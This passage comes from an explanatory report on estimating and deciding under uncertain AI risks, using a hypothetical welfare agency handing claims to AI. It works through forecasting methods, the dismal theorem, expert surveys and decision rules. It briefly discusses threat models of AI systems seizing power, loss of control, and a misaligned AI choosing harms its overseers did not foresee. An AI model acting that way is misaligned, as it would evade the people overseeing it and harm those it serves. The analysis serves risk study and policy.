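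Carpenter and colleagues compare their estimate, which covers observed and imagined events, with that of an analyst who doesn't imagine events systematically. She uses the observed events and happens to notice a fraction π of the imagined risk. If there are several imagined risks, numbered k, the gap between her expected loss and theirs is

the sum over k of (π_k − 1)λ_kξ_k

Since π is less than 1, her estimate is always too low. If she notices a quarter of the risk of drift, she misses 15,375 of the 20,500 months a year. She also underestimates the variance. If she gradually gets better at noticing risks, scenario-writing helps most in the early rounds.

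This result is weaker than it sounds, because Carpenter and colleagues measure her "bias" against their own estimate instead of the true risk. Anyone who leaves out a positive number will get a smaller total. They allow for underwriters who misjudge losses, but assume that overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average, so misjudgments only make the estimate less precise.

The exercise can make a forecast worse if underwriters systematically overestimate the expected losses from disasters. Suppose they estimate that the drift would happen once in 50 years, but the true rate is once in 500. The true expected loss is then 2,050 months a year. An analyst who ignores the drift underestimates the loss by 2,050 months a year, while the underwriters overestimate it by 18,450. Adding a scenario brings the total for listed harms closer to the truth only if the scenario's estimated loss is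 less than twice its true expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues claim that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios. That is reasonable if the bias affects which disasters people think of, but not if it greatly inflates the estimated losses.

Adding up separate scenarios can also make the total too low. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explores how harms such as unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks could interact and do far more damage together than separately. If the drift happened while AI was also putting many people out of work, more of the people refused would have no wages to live on. Expected losses can still be added when two events merely tend to coincide, but not when one makes the other worse. Some scenarios therefore need to combine harms. A list of 20 harms contains 190 pairs, so the writers would have to start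 with pairs that share a cause.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that AI could help write the stories. That would take little work, but if every team used similar models, they might all overlook the same dangers. No trial has tested how well the full method works, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out is to try it.

### Leaving room for "something else"

However many stories the writers produce, they will miss some harms. One response is to add a catch-all entry, such as "something else goes wrong". The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) does this for the next decade or so of AI. It lists misuse, loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a global shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine. Its author expects AI to turn out well, but guesses that if it doesn't, the hot mess will be the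 reason, so the least specific entry on a list may also be the most likely. In one example of a hot mess, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the US government to restrict new models, and secret AI programmes in the United States and China end with one side tempted to strike first.

Philosophers disagree about whether a catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can coherently think about every other way the world might be. To say what "everything else" contains, the director would have to subtract her list from a complete set of possibilities, which she doesn't have. They are more comfortable with a modest catch-all that stands for whatever she thinks she may have left out. De Canson defends catch-alls in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. On her view, people who discover a possibility are learning to tell apart things they had lumped together,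 and standard probability theory can handle that.

The modest version is enough for the director, but she needs to put a number on it. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can learn which situations tend to surprise them, even though they can't predict the surprises. She could estimate the number from the agency's past. Suppose it had 20 serious problems in ten years, and only 12 were on its list of risks beforehand. If the other eight were about as harmful on average, she should multiply her total for listed harms by 20/12, or about 1.7. This is a rough correction based on an agency run by people, and one run by AI might produce more surprises.

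### Changing the odds after a discovery

Suppose refusals have risen, and the director is 60% sure that the cause is weaker claims and 40% sure that it is a fault in reading scanned letters. Then somebody suggests a third cause, drift, which she had never considered. If she gives it 25%, she has to lower the other two by a total of 25 percentage points.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they call reverse Bayesianism. Ordinary Bayesian updating tells people how to change their probabilities when they learn that something they had already considered is true. Karni and Vierø's rule covers possibilities they had not considered, and tells them to keep the old ones in the same proportion. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities that she already took seriously, P is her old probability and P⁺ her new one, then

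P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B)

The probability of weaker claims should therefore fall to 45% and that of scanning faults to 30%, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 2. This seems sensible if the possibility of drift doesn't affect which of the other two is more likely.

But sometimes learning of a new possibility can reasonably change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, gives the example of a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him. He now thinks an affair is less likely than he did before, relative to the two simply being good friends.

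The same could happen at the agency. The director first thinks the model is equally likely to be sound or faulty. She then sees that few people appeal. She expects few appeals 90% of the time from a sound model and 10% of the time from a faulty one, so she now favours a sound model by 9 to 1. Later she realises that sick people may be giving up instead of appealing. If she therefore raises the 10% to 45%, the odds fall to 2 to 1, even though she has no new data.

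A defender of the rule could say that she should have thought of this before, or that she really took two steps, first adding a possibility and then learning something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she lacked an idea she needed for the inference, and that no separate evidence prompts the supposed second step. Their reply is convincing here, because the thought that people give up is what changed her mind.

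In the loop of writers and underwriters, Carpenter and colleagues treat the rounds as independent, so a new story adds to the total without changing earlier prices. If Steele and Stefánsson are right, underwriters should review the old stories whenever a new one changes how they understand the evidence.

### Does imagining disasters make people too gloomy?

A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. The bomb in the Atlanta story had almost no chance of going off at that exact corner and hour. Underwriters therefore have to price a group of similar events, and deciding how broad to make the group again raises the problem of choosing a reference class.

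Carpenter and colleagues' main protection is to keep the writers apart from the underwriters, who can read a frightening story sceptically and give it a very low frequency. They show that this helps if underwriters become accurate enough as the imagined disaster gets bigger, but they only assume that underwriters do. If the underwriters are frightened too, one inflated price could raise the estimate enough for a regulator to ban the technology. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it. The agency could test for the problem by giving half the underwriters a vivid version of a story and the other half a bare summary, then comparing their prices.

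Tyler Cowen's complaint that destruction is easier to describe than adaptation applies to stories like these. Carpenter and colleagues accept part of it, and say that any worst-case exercise should also consider humanity's likely best response. The drift story includes adaptation as the chances that the agency or outsiders stop the drift. An optimist might think that each would fail only 10% of the time instead of 50%. That lowers the frequency from 2% a year to 0.08%, and the expected loss from 20,500 months of benefit to 820. The optimist's expected loss is then 25 times smaller than the underwriters', even if they agree completely about how bad two years of drift would be.

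*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change, and warns that the response to AI could also be slow. Robodebt continued for three years despite public criticism, which suggests that ten per cent is too low for the outside step, at least where a government wants the savings. Those who cause harm can also adapt. Carpenter and colleagues note that criminals could learn from published stories and that a misaligned AI system might choose harms its overseers hadn't imagined. They suggest keeping some stories secret, although that would make it harder for others to check them.

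Unforeseen benefits belong on the list too. Carpenter and colleagues leave benefits out of their model, and Bales sets them aside to concentrate on how things could go wrong. That is fine for finding dangers, but a decision on a handover has to count the benefits as well. The welfare director's model makes 12,000 fewer ordinary wrong refusals a year than the caseworkers do, so claimants receive 48,000 months of welfare payments they would otherwise have missed. The drift would cancel out this gain only if it happened more often than about once in 21 years.

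Some benefits will be missing from her table for the same reason that some harms are. Steele and Stefánsson describe Iceland's decision to build its first hydropower plant in 1904, when importing coal seemed to some a workable alternative. The people who chose hydropower didn't know one of the best reasons for doing so, which was that burning coal would warm the climate. An AI-run agency might also turn out to do something useful that nobody planned, such as spotting a new industrial disease from patterns in the claims.

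Unseen harms and unseen benefits don't necessarily cancel out. The director could review the agency's earlier computer systems and count how many surprises were harmful and how many were welcome. The harmful ones probably left more records, so the count may overstate their share.

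## Forecasting the size and probability of harm

Once the welfare director has a list of harms, she has to estimate how likely each one is and how bad it could get, usually from very little data. A common shortcut is to calculate an average and a spread from the data and treat both as the true values, which makes extreme outcomes look much rarer than the evidence justifies.

### What three observations can tell her

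Suppose she tries the model for a month in three districts of equal size, and it wrongly refuses 180 claims in one, 200 in another and 220 in the third. The average is 200 and the sample standard deviation, s, is 20. She wants to know the chance that a fourth district will have more than 300 wrong refusals, which is five sample standard deviations above the average.

If results followed a bell curve and she knew that its true average was 200 and its true standard deviation was 20, the chance would be about 3 in 10 million. But she has estimated both numbers from only three results, so the true standard deviation could easily be larger. If it were 60, three districts would still come out at least this close together about one time in ten.

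The Student-t distribution allows for this. Call the average of the n past results x̄ and the next result X.

1. The gap X − x̄ varies because X varies and because x̄ is only an estimate. If σ is the true standard deviation, the standard deviation of the gap is σ√(1 + 1/n).
2. She doesn't know σ, so she uses s. The ratio T = (X − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/n)) follows a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever σ is.
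3. With three results there are 2 degrees of freedom, and a gap of 5s gives T = 5/√(4/3), or about 4.33.
4. With 2 degrees of freedom, the chance that T exceeds a value t is ½[1 − t/√(2 + t²)]. At 4.33 this is ½(1 − 0.951), or about 2.5%.

So the chance is about 1 in 40, more than 80,000 times the bell-curve figure. It falls quickly as she collects more results.

| Past results | Chance that the next is more than 5s above the average |
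|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 in 40 |
| 10 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 30 | about 1 in 60,000 |
| True average and spread known | about 1 in 3.5 million |

The 2.5% means that if people repeatedly drew three results from a bell curve and calculated this limit each time, the next result would exceed it 2.5% of the time. It doesn't mean that districts vary this much. The tail is fat because the director doesn't know how much they vary, so information can thin it. If years of audits elsewhere showed that the spread between districts is never much above 20, she could use a far lower figure.

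The calculation also assumes that the fourth district resembles the other three and that its errors are independent of theirs. A national handover could break both assumptions, and this would not be apparent from the formula's result.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) assumed the same kind of ignorance when he asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries.

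Let C be future consumption after climate damage, with today's level set at 1, and let Y be its natural logarithm. An extra unit is worth more to people who are poorer. Weitzman gives it the value C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If f(y) is the probability density of Y and β is a discount for time, the extra unit is worth

E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, the probability of a disaster falls faster than its severity rises, and the integral is finite. But if people have to learn the spread from past observations, f(y) is a Student-t distribution. Its tail shrinks only as a power of y, while e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, so the integral is infinite. (Weitzman treats the average as known, which simplifies the calculation without changing the result.) The integral remains infinite with any finite amount of data. Taken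 literally, this means that no sacrifice today would be too large. The result became known as the dismal theorem.

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives a simpler version that shows what the result depends on. Nordhaus assumes that the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, and that the loss people suffer grows as c^(1−α), where α plays the role of η. We can divide disasters into bands, each with half the consumption of the one before.

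| Nordhaus's values | Each halving multiplies the loss by | Each halving divides the probability by | Each band adds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2.5, k = 1.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 | half as much as the last | finite |
| α = 3.5, k = 1 | 5.7 | 4 | 1.4 times as much as the last | infinite |

The theorem requires losses that grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and probabilities that shrink too slowly to offset that growth. A fat tail alone isn't enough, since both rows have one.

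Nordhaus doubts that people value anything in this way. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions, humanity should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of total ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

He also points out that the theorem doesn't take policies into account. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, the harm they would do is the same under every policy and shouldn't affect the choice. Likewise, some of the worst outcomes on the welfare director's list might come from AI systems in other countries, whatever she does with disability claims, and she should weigh only the harm that her decision would change.

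Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally either. He proposed capping the loss with a figure for the value of civilisation, similar to the values economists put on saving a life. The answer then depends mainly on the cap, which nobody knows how to set. In a later reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared much more about the basic ideas than the technicalities.

Evidence on the theorem is mixed even for climate change, where researchers have far more data than for AI. Nordhaus found that the tail of historical collapses in consumption was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2021) examined estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem, the third did under some conditions, and a survey of published estimates gave it qualified support.

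For an AI-run agency, a weaker idea from Nordhaus, weak tail dominance, is more useful. It means that rare events strongly affect a decision, but considering ever rarer ones eventually stops changing it. The director can test for this by adding rarer and rarer harms until her decision stops changing. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a failure stops benefits for all 2 million recipients for a year. That adds 24,000 months of missed benefits to the expected yearly loss, about half as much as the model's ordinary mistakes. A 1-in-100,000 chance that they lose their benefits for 20 years adds only 4,800 months. But she could not run a trial to tell whether that chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, and at 1 in 10,000 it would add 48,000 months, as much as all the ordinary mistakes together.

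### A wider spread of values

A wide spread of possible outcomes can also reverse a comparison between two options. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, raises this possibility in a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He expects future AI systems to have better values on average than a randomly chosen human, because developers can reward good behaviour far more consistently than evolution did. But people know much less about what an AI system's values will be, so the range of possibilities is wider. If only AI systems with very bad values would seize control of the world, the wider range makes the values of those that seize it worse on average.

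Suppose, for illustration, that human values have an average score of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AI values have an average of 60 with a standard deviation of 30. Suppose also that both sets of scores follow bell curves, and that any human or AI scoring below 30 would seize power given the chance.

| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 60 |
| Share below 30 | 2% | 16% |
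| Average score of those below 30 | 26 | 14 |

The AI systems are better than the humans on average, but more of them would seize power, and those that seized it would be worse than the humans who did.

Davidson doesn't think this settles the matter, because whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their goals are than on whether they respect laws and other people's rights. An AI system could have fairly good goals but lack that respect. In the made-up example, suppose the same shares of humans and AI systems would seize power, but the correlation between willingness to do so and bad values is only 0.3. The values of those who seized power would then average about 43 for humans and 46 for AI systems, so the AI systems' values would again be better. With these numbers, the argument for greater concern about AI works only if the correlation is above about 0.45.

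He adds that humans also vary widely. The people most likely to seize power may be unusually selfish or cruel, and sadism and revenge seem more likely in a human than in an AI system. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

His conclusion relies on optimism about training, which he acknowledges may not last. Developers may increasingly train AI by rewarding it for finishing tasks, which selects for productivity instead of kindness. But the point about spread is also useful for forecasting many harms other than takeovers. The welfare director should compare the worst plausible versions of the model and of her present office, as well as the averages, and ask which versions would be hardest to remove.

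### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecast is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the chance if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

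P(X|A) is the report's figure, P(¬A) is the chance that the argument is flawed, and P(X|¬A), the fallback, is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose an engineer tells the welfare director that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a way that nobody can repair. She thinks his argument is 99% likely to be sound and that the risk is 1% if it isn't. The overall chance is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that his argument is unsound, so further work on the one-in-a-million figure would be largely wasted.

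Suppose a pessimist puts the chance at 50%, and the director thinks the pessimist's argument is 60% likely to be sound. With the same fallback of 1%, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 30%. Allowing for model error raises very low estimates and lowers high ones. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates the effect with an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning. Anyone relying only on that model should be much less confident that the incumbent will win, because the model could easily be flawed.

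Doubt about a model moves an estimate towards the fallback, so it is reassuring only if the fallback is low. The fallback can be a base rate from a reference class, but base rates vary widely. Freitas-Groff's priors for human extinction range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. If the director used fallbacks across that range, the engineer's estimate would become anything from 2 in a million to 1 in 600, while the pessimist's would stay between 30% and 37%.

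#### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Even in hospitals, where lives depend on correct doses, staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

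"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory left out the heating of rock by radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

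The chance that the argument is sound is P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C), where T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculations are adequate. The welfare director's safety case might rest on the theory that wrongly refused claimants appeal, a model of how many do, and a spreadsheet for the calculations. If she puts the chance that each is adequate at 95% for the theory, 90% for the model given the theory, and 98% for the calculations, the whole case is about 84% likely to be sound. Separating the parts also shows her that she should check the model first, because it has the lowest figure.

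Physicists faced this problem publicly when they assessed the safety of an American particle collider. Before it opened, they estimated that the chance of it destroying the Earth through an exotic form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk they calculated. The argument did contain a mistake, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. The collider ran for five years before anyone corrected this, and the corrected estimate was even lower.

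According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write a safety analysis for a later collider, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that small.

#### Objections to the formula

One objection is that uncertainty could just as easily lower a risk. That is true for middling estimates, but when an estimate is one in a billion, almost any fallback estimate is higher. Another objection is that following the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for a pencil to do this, and that keeping hold of it seems just as likely to cause disaster, so the two risks cancel out. This reply applies to vague fears with no mechanism, but it doesn't dispose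 of worries about AI, because people have described ways a handover could go wrong.

Independent arguments can reduce the chance of error, but never to zero. The later collider's safety analysis used three. The first was that any black holes it made should evaporate. The second was that any that didn't evaporate should keep an electric charge, and if these were dangerous, similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have harmed the Earth. The third, in case the first two failed, was that neutral black holes capable of destroying the Earth quickly would also have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

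If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both are flawed. The director would gain much less from two safety reports that both assume that sick people appeal, or from two written by AI models with similar blind spots.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

The formula still needs numbers, and for harms with no track record they usually come from experts. The largest recent attempt to compare AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT and the University of Queensland. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts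 completed all of them.

For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years. They did this once for business as usual and once for a world where governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030.

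| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigation, only five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 stayed above 5%. So experts thought practical measures could roughly halve some of the largest risks, but the study had no question about which measures would do this. Its description of mitigation was deliberately brief, so one expert may have pictured strict licensing and another a few voluntary standards.

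"Catastrophic" is also a broad term that could mean more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. Many past events have exceeded the financial threshold, including Hurricane Katrina, the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, and the 2008 financial crisis. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot, partly because estimates of yearly damage from cybercrime already exceeded the lower figure. Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths implies $100,000 per death, far below the value that governments in rich countries usually put on preventing one.

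So the 21% chance of catastrophe in this study could mostly reflect expensive cyberattacks, which would be terrible but a society could recover from them, rather than something unprecedented. The figures provide little evidence about premise 3 of the argument for caution, that past harms set no upper limit.

The 24 figures also don't include the overall probability of a catastrophe from AI, which Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate. University of Queensland (2026) nevertheless announced that experts saw at least a 10% chance of one over five years. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10% if they always occurred together and 85% if they were independent. If the figure of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is right, the overall probability is at least that high.

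The experts may also be more pessimistic than others in their field. Some volunteered for the study, only 20% of the invited people whom the researchers could track accepted, and the experts rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, and warn that specialists without a forecasting record often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do.

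### Forecasting tournaments and their record

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events, usually months or a few years ahead. The specialists' median estimate was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%.

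Saeri and colleagues note that estimates from such tournaments put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Their own estimate is 21.5%, but the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was much higher, at about 800 million deaths. Someone could consistently believe in a 20% chance of $100 billion in losses and a 0.1% chance of 800 million deaths. Comparing the percentages without the definitions therefore makes the disagreement look much larger than it is.

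Discussion hasn't resolved the disagreement about extinction. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a later exercise in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger spent weeks examining each other's arguments. At the end, their median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were still around 20% for the worried group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

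Nobody can check those estimates yet, but some of the tournament's forecasts about AI progress can now be compared with what happened. The superforecasters' median date for AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on the institute's later panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

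This record is a good reason to distrust low estimates of risk that depend on AI developing slowly. Someone who puts the risk by 2030 near zero because they think capable systems are decades away should raise that estimate. The record is much weaker evidence about how dangerous those systems will be, since a sceptic could accept that AI is progressing quickly and still expect people to control it. The specialists were less wrong about mathematics, but predicting the speed of progress more accurately doesn't make them right about harm.

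### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They consider three ways to make such an estimate. Insurers use records of past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgment, and they think putting a number on it makes it look more precise than it is.

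They also argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at estimating very small chances. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.01% chance, and none happens. That result favours the second forecaster by less than 3 to 1, even though their estimates differ a hundredfold. There aren't even 100 unrelated questions about AI catastrophes to score.

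Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that governments owe people reasons they can examine, particularly for policies that restrict what people may do. Citizens can check accident statistics but not an expert's hunch. If officials multiply an unverifiable probability by an enormous loss, they can justify almost any restriction, much as the dismal theorem would justify spending $10 trillion on an asteroid that will almost certainly miss. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

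The main reply is that a decision can imply a probability even if nobody states one. If the welfare director cares about expected outcomes and approves a permanent handover that would bring either a benefit of 1 or a loss of 100, she is acting as if the chance of the loss were below about 1%. Stating the figure at least lets others challenge it. But this reply works best for decisions that she can't undo. If she can start with one district and stop, she may not need to settle whether the chance is 0.1% or 5%.

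Unreliability counts against low estimates as much as high ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor's case gives no reassurance about the danger itself.

Defenders of forecasting can also point to questions that will have answers soon. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a theory predicts small, common failures as well as rare disasters, people can test it on the small failures. An expert who expects AI agencies to make catastrophic errors should be able to predict how many minor errors those agencies will make next year. But forecasting minor errors accurately wouldn't show that the expert understands a failure that occurs only after humans lose control.

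Expert judgment can easily be treated as firmer evidence than it is, as happens in Saeri and colleagues' work. They say in a footnote that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. But they also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many frameworks for managing risk, and they cite American guidance on dams. Dam engineers have records of past failures and tested theories of how water and concrete behave, whereas the AI figures summarise answers to a questionnaire. The comparison is a fair way to say that the experts' beliefs, if true, would demand action, but it doesn't show that the risk has passed a safety limit.

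Public debate often lacks even this much detail. Gulf News' *Panel warns apocalyptic AI rhetoric obscures real but uncertain technology risks* reports on a United Nations event in September 2026. Soon before the event, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic had said that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and to discuss both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks rationally.

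Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single probability estimate for AI catastrophe should not trigger a law. But a range, given with the reasons for it, can help people see where they disagree. For example, if two officials disagree only about the fallback, they can stop arguing about the engineer's calculations.

### Reporting a forecast

A forecaster can make a number easier to use, and harder to misuse, by following six rules:

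1. Define the event, the deadline and the threshold, and give the chance of the same event without the handover.
2. Give a range and say which assumption produces each end.
3. Report the argument's own estimate, the chance that the argument is sound and the fallback separately before combining them.
4. Show how much of the expected loss comes from the rarest outcomes, and whether anything limits their size.
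5. Say who made the estimates, how they were chosen and how their earlier forecasts turned out.
6. Name an early result that would change the estimate.

The welfare director's report on a single harm might look like this, again with made-up figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | One fault causes at least 50,000 wrong refusals within five years of the handover |
| Same event with caseworkers | Below 0.1% |
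| Estimate if the argument is sound | 2%, assuming caseworkers recheck 500 random claims a month |
| Chance that the argument is sound | 80% |
| Fallback | 5% if earlier computer systems are a good guide, 20% if only those without human sign-off are |
| Combined range | About 3% to 6% |
| Rarest outcomes | Faults affecting all 2 million recipients cause a third of the expected loss |
| Forecasters | Four agency staff and two outsiders, who together foresaw 12 of the last 20 serious problems |
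| Early warning | More than 16 errors in the monthly sample, two months running |

The combined range runs from 2.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5%) to 5.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%). The table shows that the 2% depends on the monthly checks, so readers can see why it no longer applies if the agency stops them.

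## Choosing a decision rule when the odds are unknown

Even with a forecast that puts the chance of disaster between 3% and 6%, the welfare director needs a decision rule to choose whether to hand her agency's claims over to AI. A decision rule is a way to get from what she knows about the outcomes to a choice. Anyone who argues that unknown odds justify caution is relying on such a rule, and several well-known rules lead to different choices.

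### One table and three rules

Suppose the director has three options. She can hand every claim to AI at once and dismiss the caseworkers (full delegation), hand over one district at a time while keeping enough caseworkers to take the work back (staged delegation), or keep AI out. The table scores each option in three situations that differ in how well AI would do the job. The scores are illustrative and measure how much better or worse off people would be than they are today, so keeping AI out always scores 0.

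| Option | AI works well | AI fails in ordinary ways | AI fails beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | 100 | −20 | −1,000 |
| Staged delegation | 70 | 30 | −80 |
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staging produces less benefit when AI works well, because most districts have to wait for it. It does better when AI fails in ordinary ways, because the agency can fix faults found in the early districts before the other districts adopt the system.

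Under maximin, the director compares only the worst scores (−1,000, −80 and 0), so she refuses AI. She would still refuse if staging had a worst score of −1 and a best score of a million.

Under minimax regret, she looks at how far each option falls short of the best option in the same column.

| Option | AI works well | AI fails in ordinary ways | AI fails beyond repair | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
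| Full delegation | 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged delegation | 30 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| No AI | 100 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Staging has the smallest maximum regret, so the director chooses it. Unlike maximin, this rule counts a missed benefit as a loss. Its weakness is that adding an option nobody wants can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose the director also considers hiring extra caseworkers instead of using AI. Hiring would score −60 if AI works well and −10 if it fails in ordinary ways. If AI fails beyond repair, hiring would score 50, because the agency could help claimants from other agencies that had relied on AI. That is now the best score in the last column, so the largest regret for staging rises to 130. The largest regret for refusing AI stays at 100, and for hiring it is 160. Under this rule the director should now refuse AI, even though the only change is the addition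 of an option she will reject.

Expected value requires probabilities. Suppose she puts the chance of ordinary failure at 9% and calls the chance of irreparable failure r, which leaves 0.91 − r for success. The expected scores are

full delegation: 100(0.91 − r) − 20(0.09) − 1,000r = 89.2 − 1,100r

staged delegation: 70(0.91 − r) + 30(0.09) − 80r = 66.4 − 150r

Full delegation is best until r reaches 22.8/950, or about 2.4%. Staging is best from there to about 44%, and refusing AI is best above that. So she doesn't need an exact probability. Two advisers who put the risk at 4% and 40% don't have to resolve their disagreement, because both would choose staging. They would have to if their estimates were 1% and 4%, because 1% is low enough to favor full delegation.

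Staging does well here largely because its loss on failure is set at −80, which assumes that someone notices the failure in time and that the caseworkers can still take over. If they have left by then and the loss is −800, staging is never the best choice on expected value, and she should delegate fully if r is below about 8% and refuse otherwise. She would also refuse under minimax regret.

### When refusing AI is the disaster

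Tyler Cowen argued that there is no quiet option, but the table treats keeping AI out as safe. Suppose an epidemic could triple the number of claims while many caseworkers are ill. Full delegation would then score 100, staging 50 and refusing AI −500. With this situation added to the table, the worst scores are −1,000 for full delegation, −80 for staging and −500 for refusing AI, so maximin favours staging.

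The epidemic might also overwhelm an agency that is halfway through a handover. If staging scores −1,200 and refusing AI scores −1,500, full delegation has the best worst-case score, at −1,000. Adding one column has therefore changed the director's choice from the most cautious option to the boldest.

She never had to ask how likely the epidemic was. If its chance were 1 in 10,000, it would lower the expected score of refusing AI by only 0.15, but under maximin it counts as much as if it were nearly certain. People who use maximin to argue against a handover therefore have to show that refusing AI could not lead to a disaster of similar size. They could start by listing the harms of refusal as carefully as the harms of AI.

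### Rules for a range of probabilities

The director often has some evidence about the odds, but not enough to settle on a single probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described how people behave in such cases, using two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because someone who thinks it is below one half should prefer that urn when black wins.

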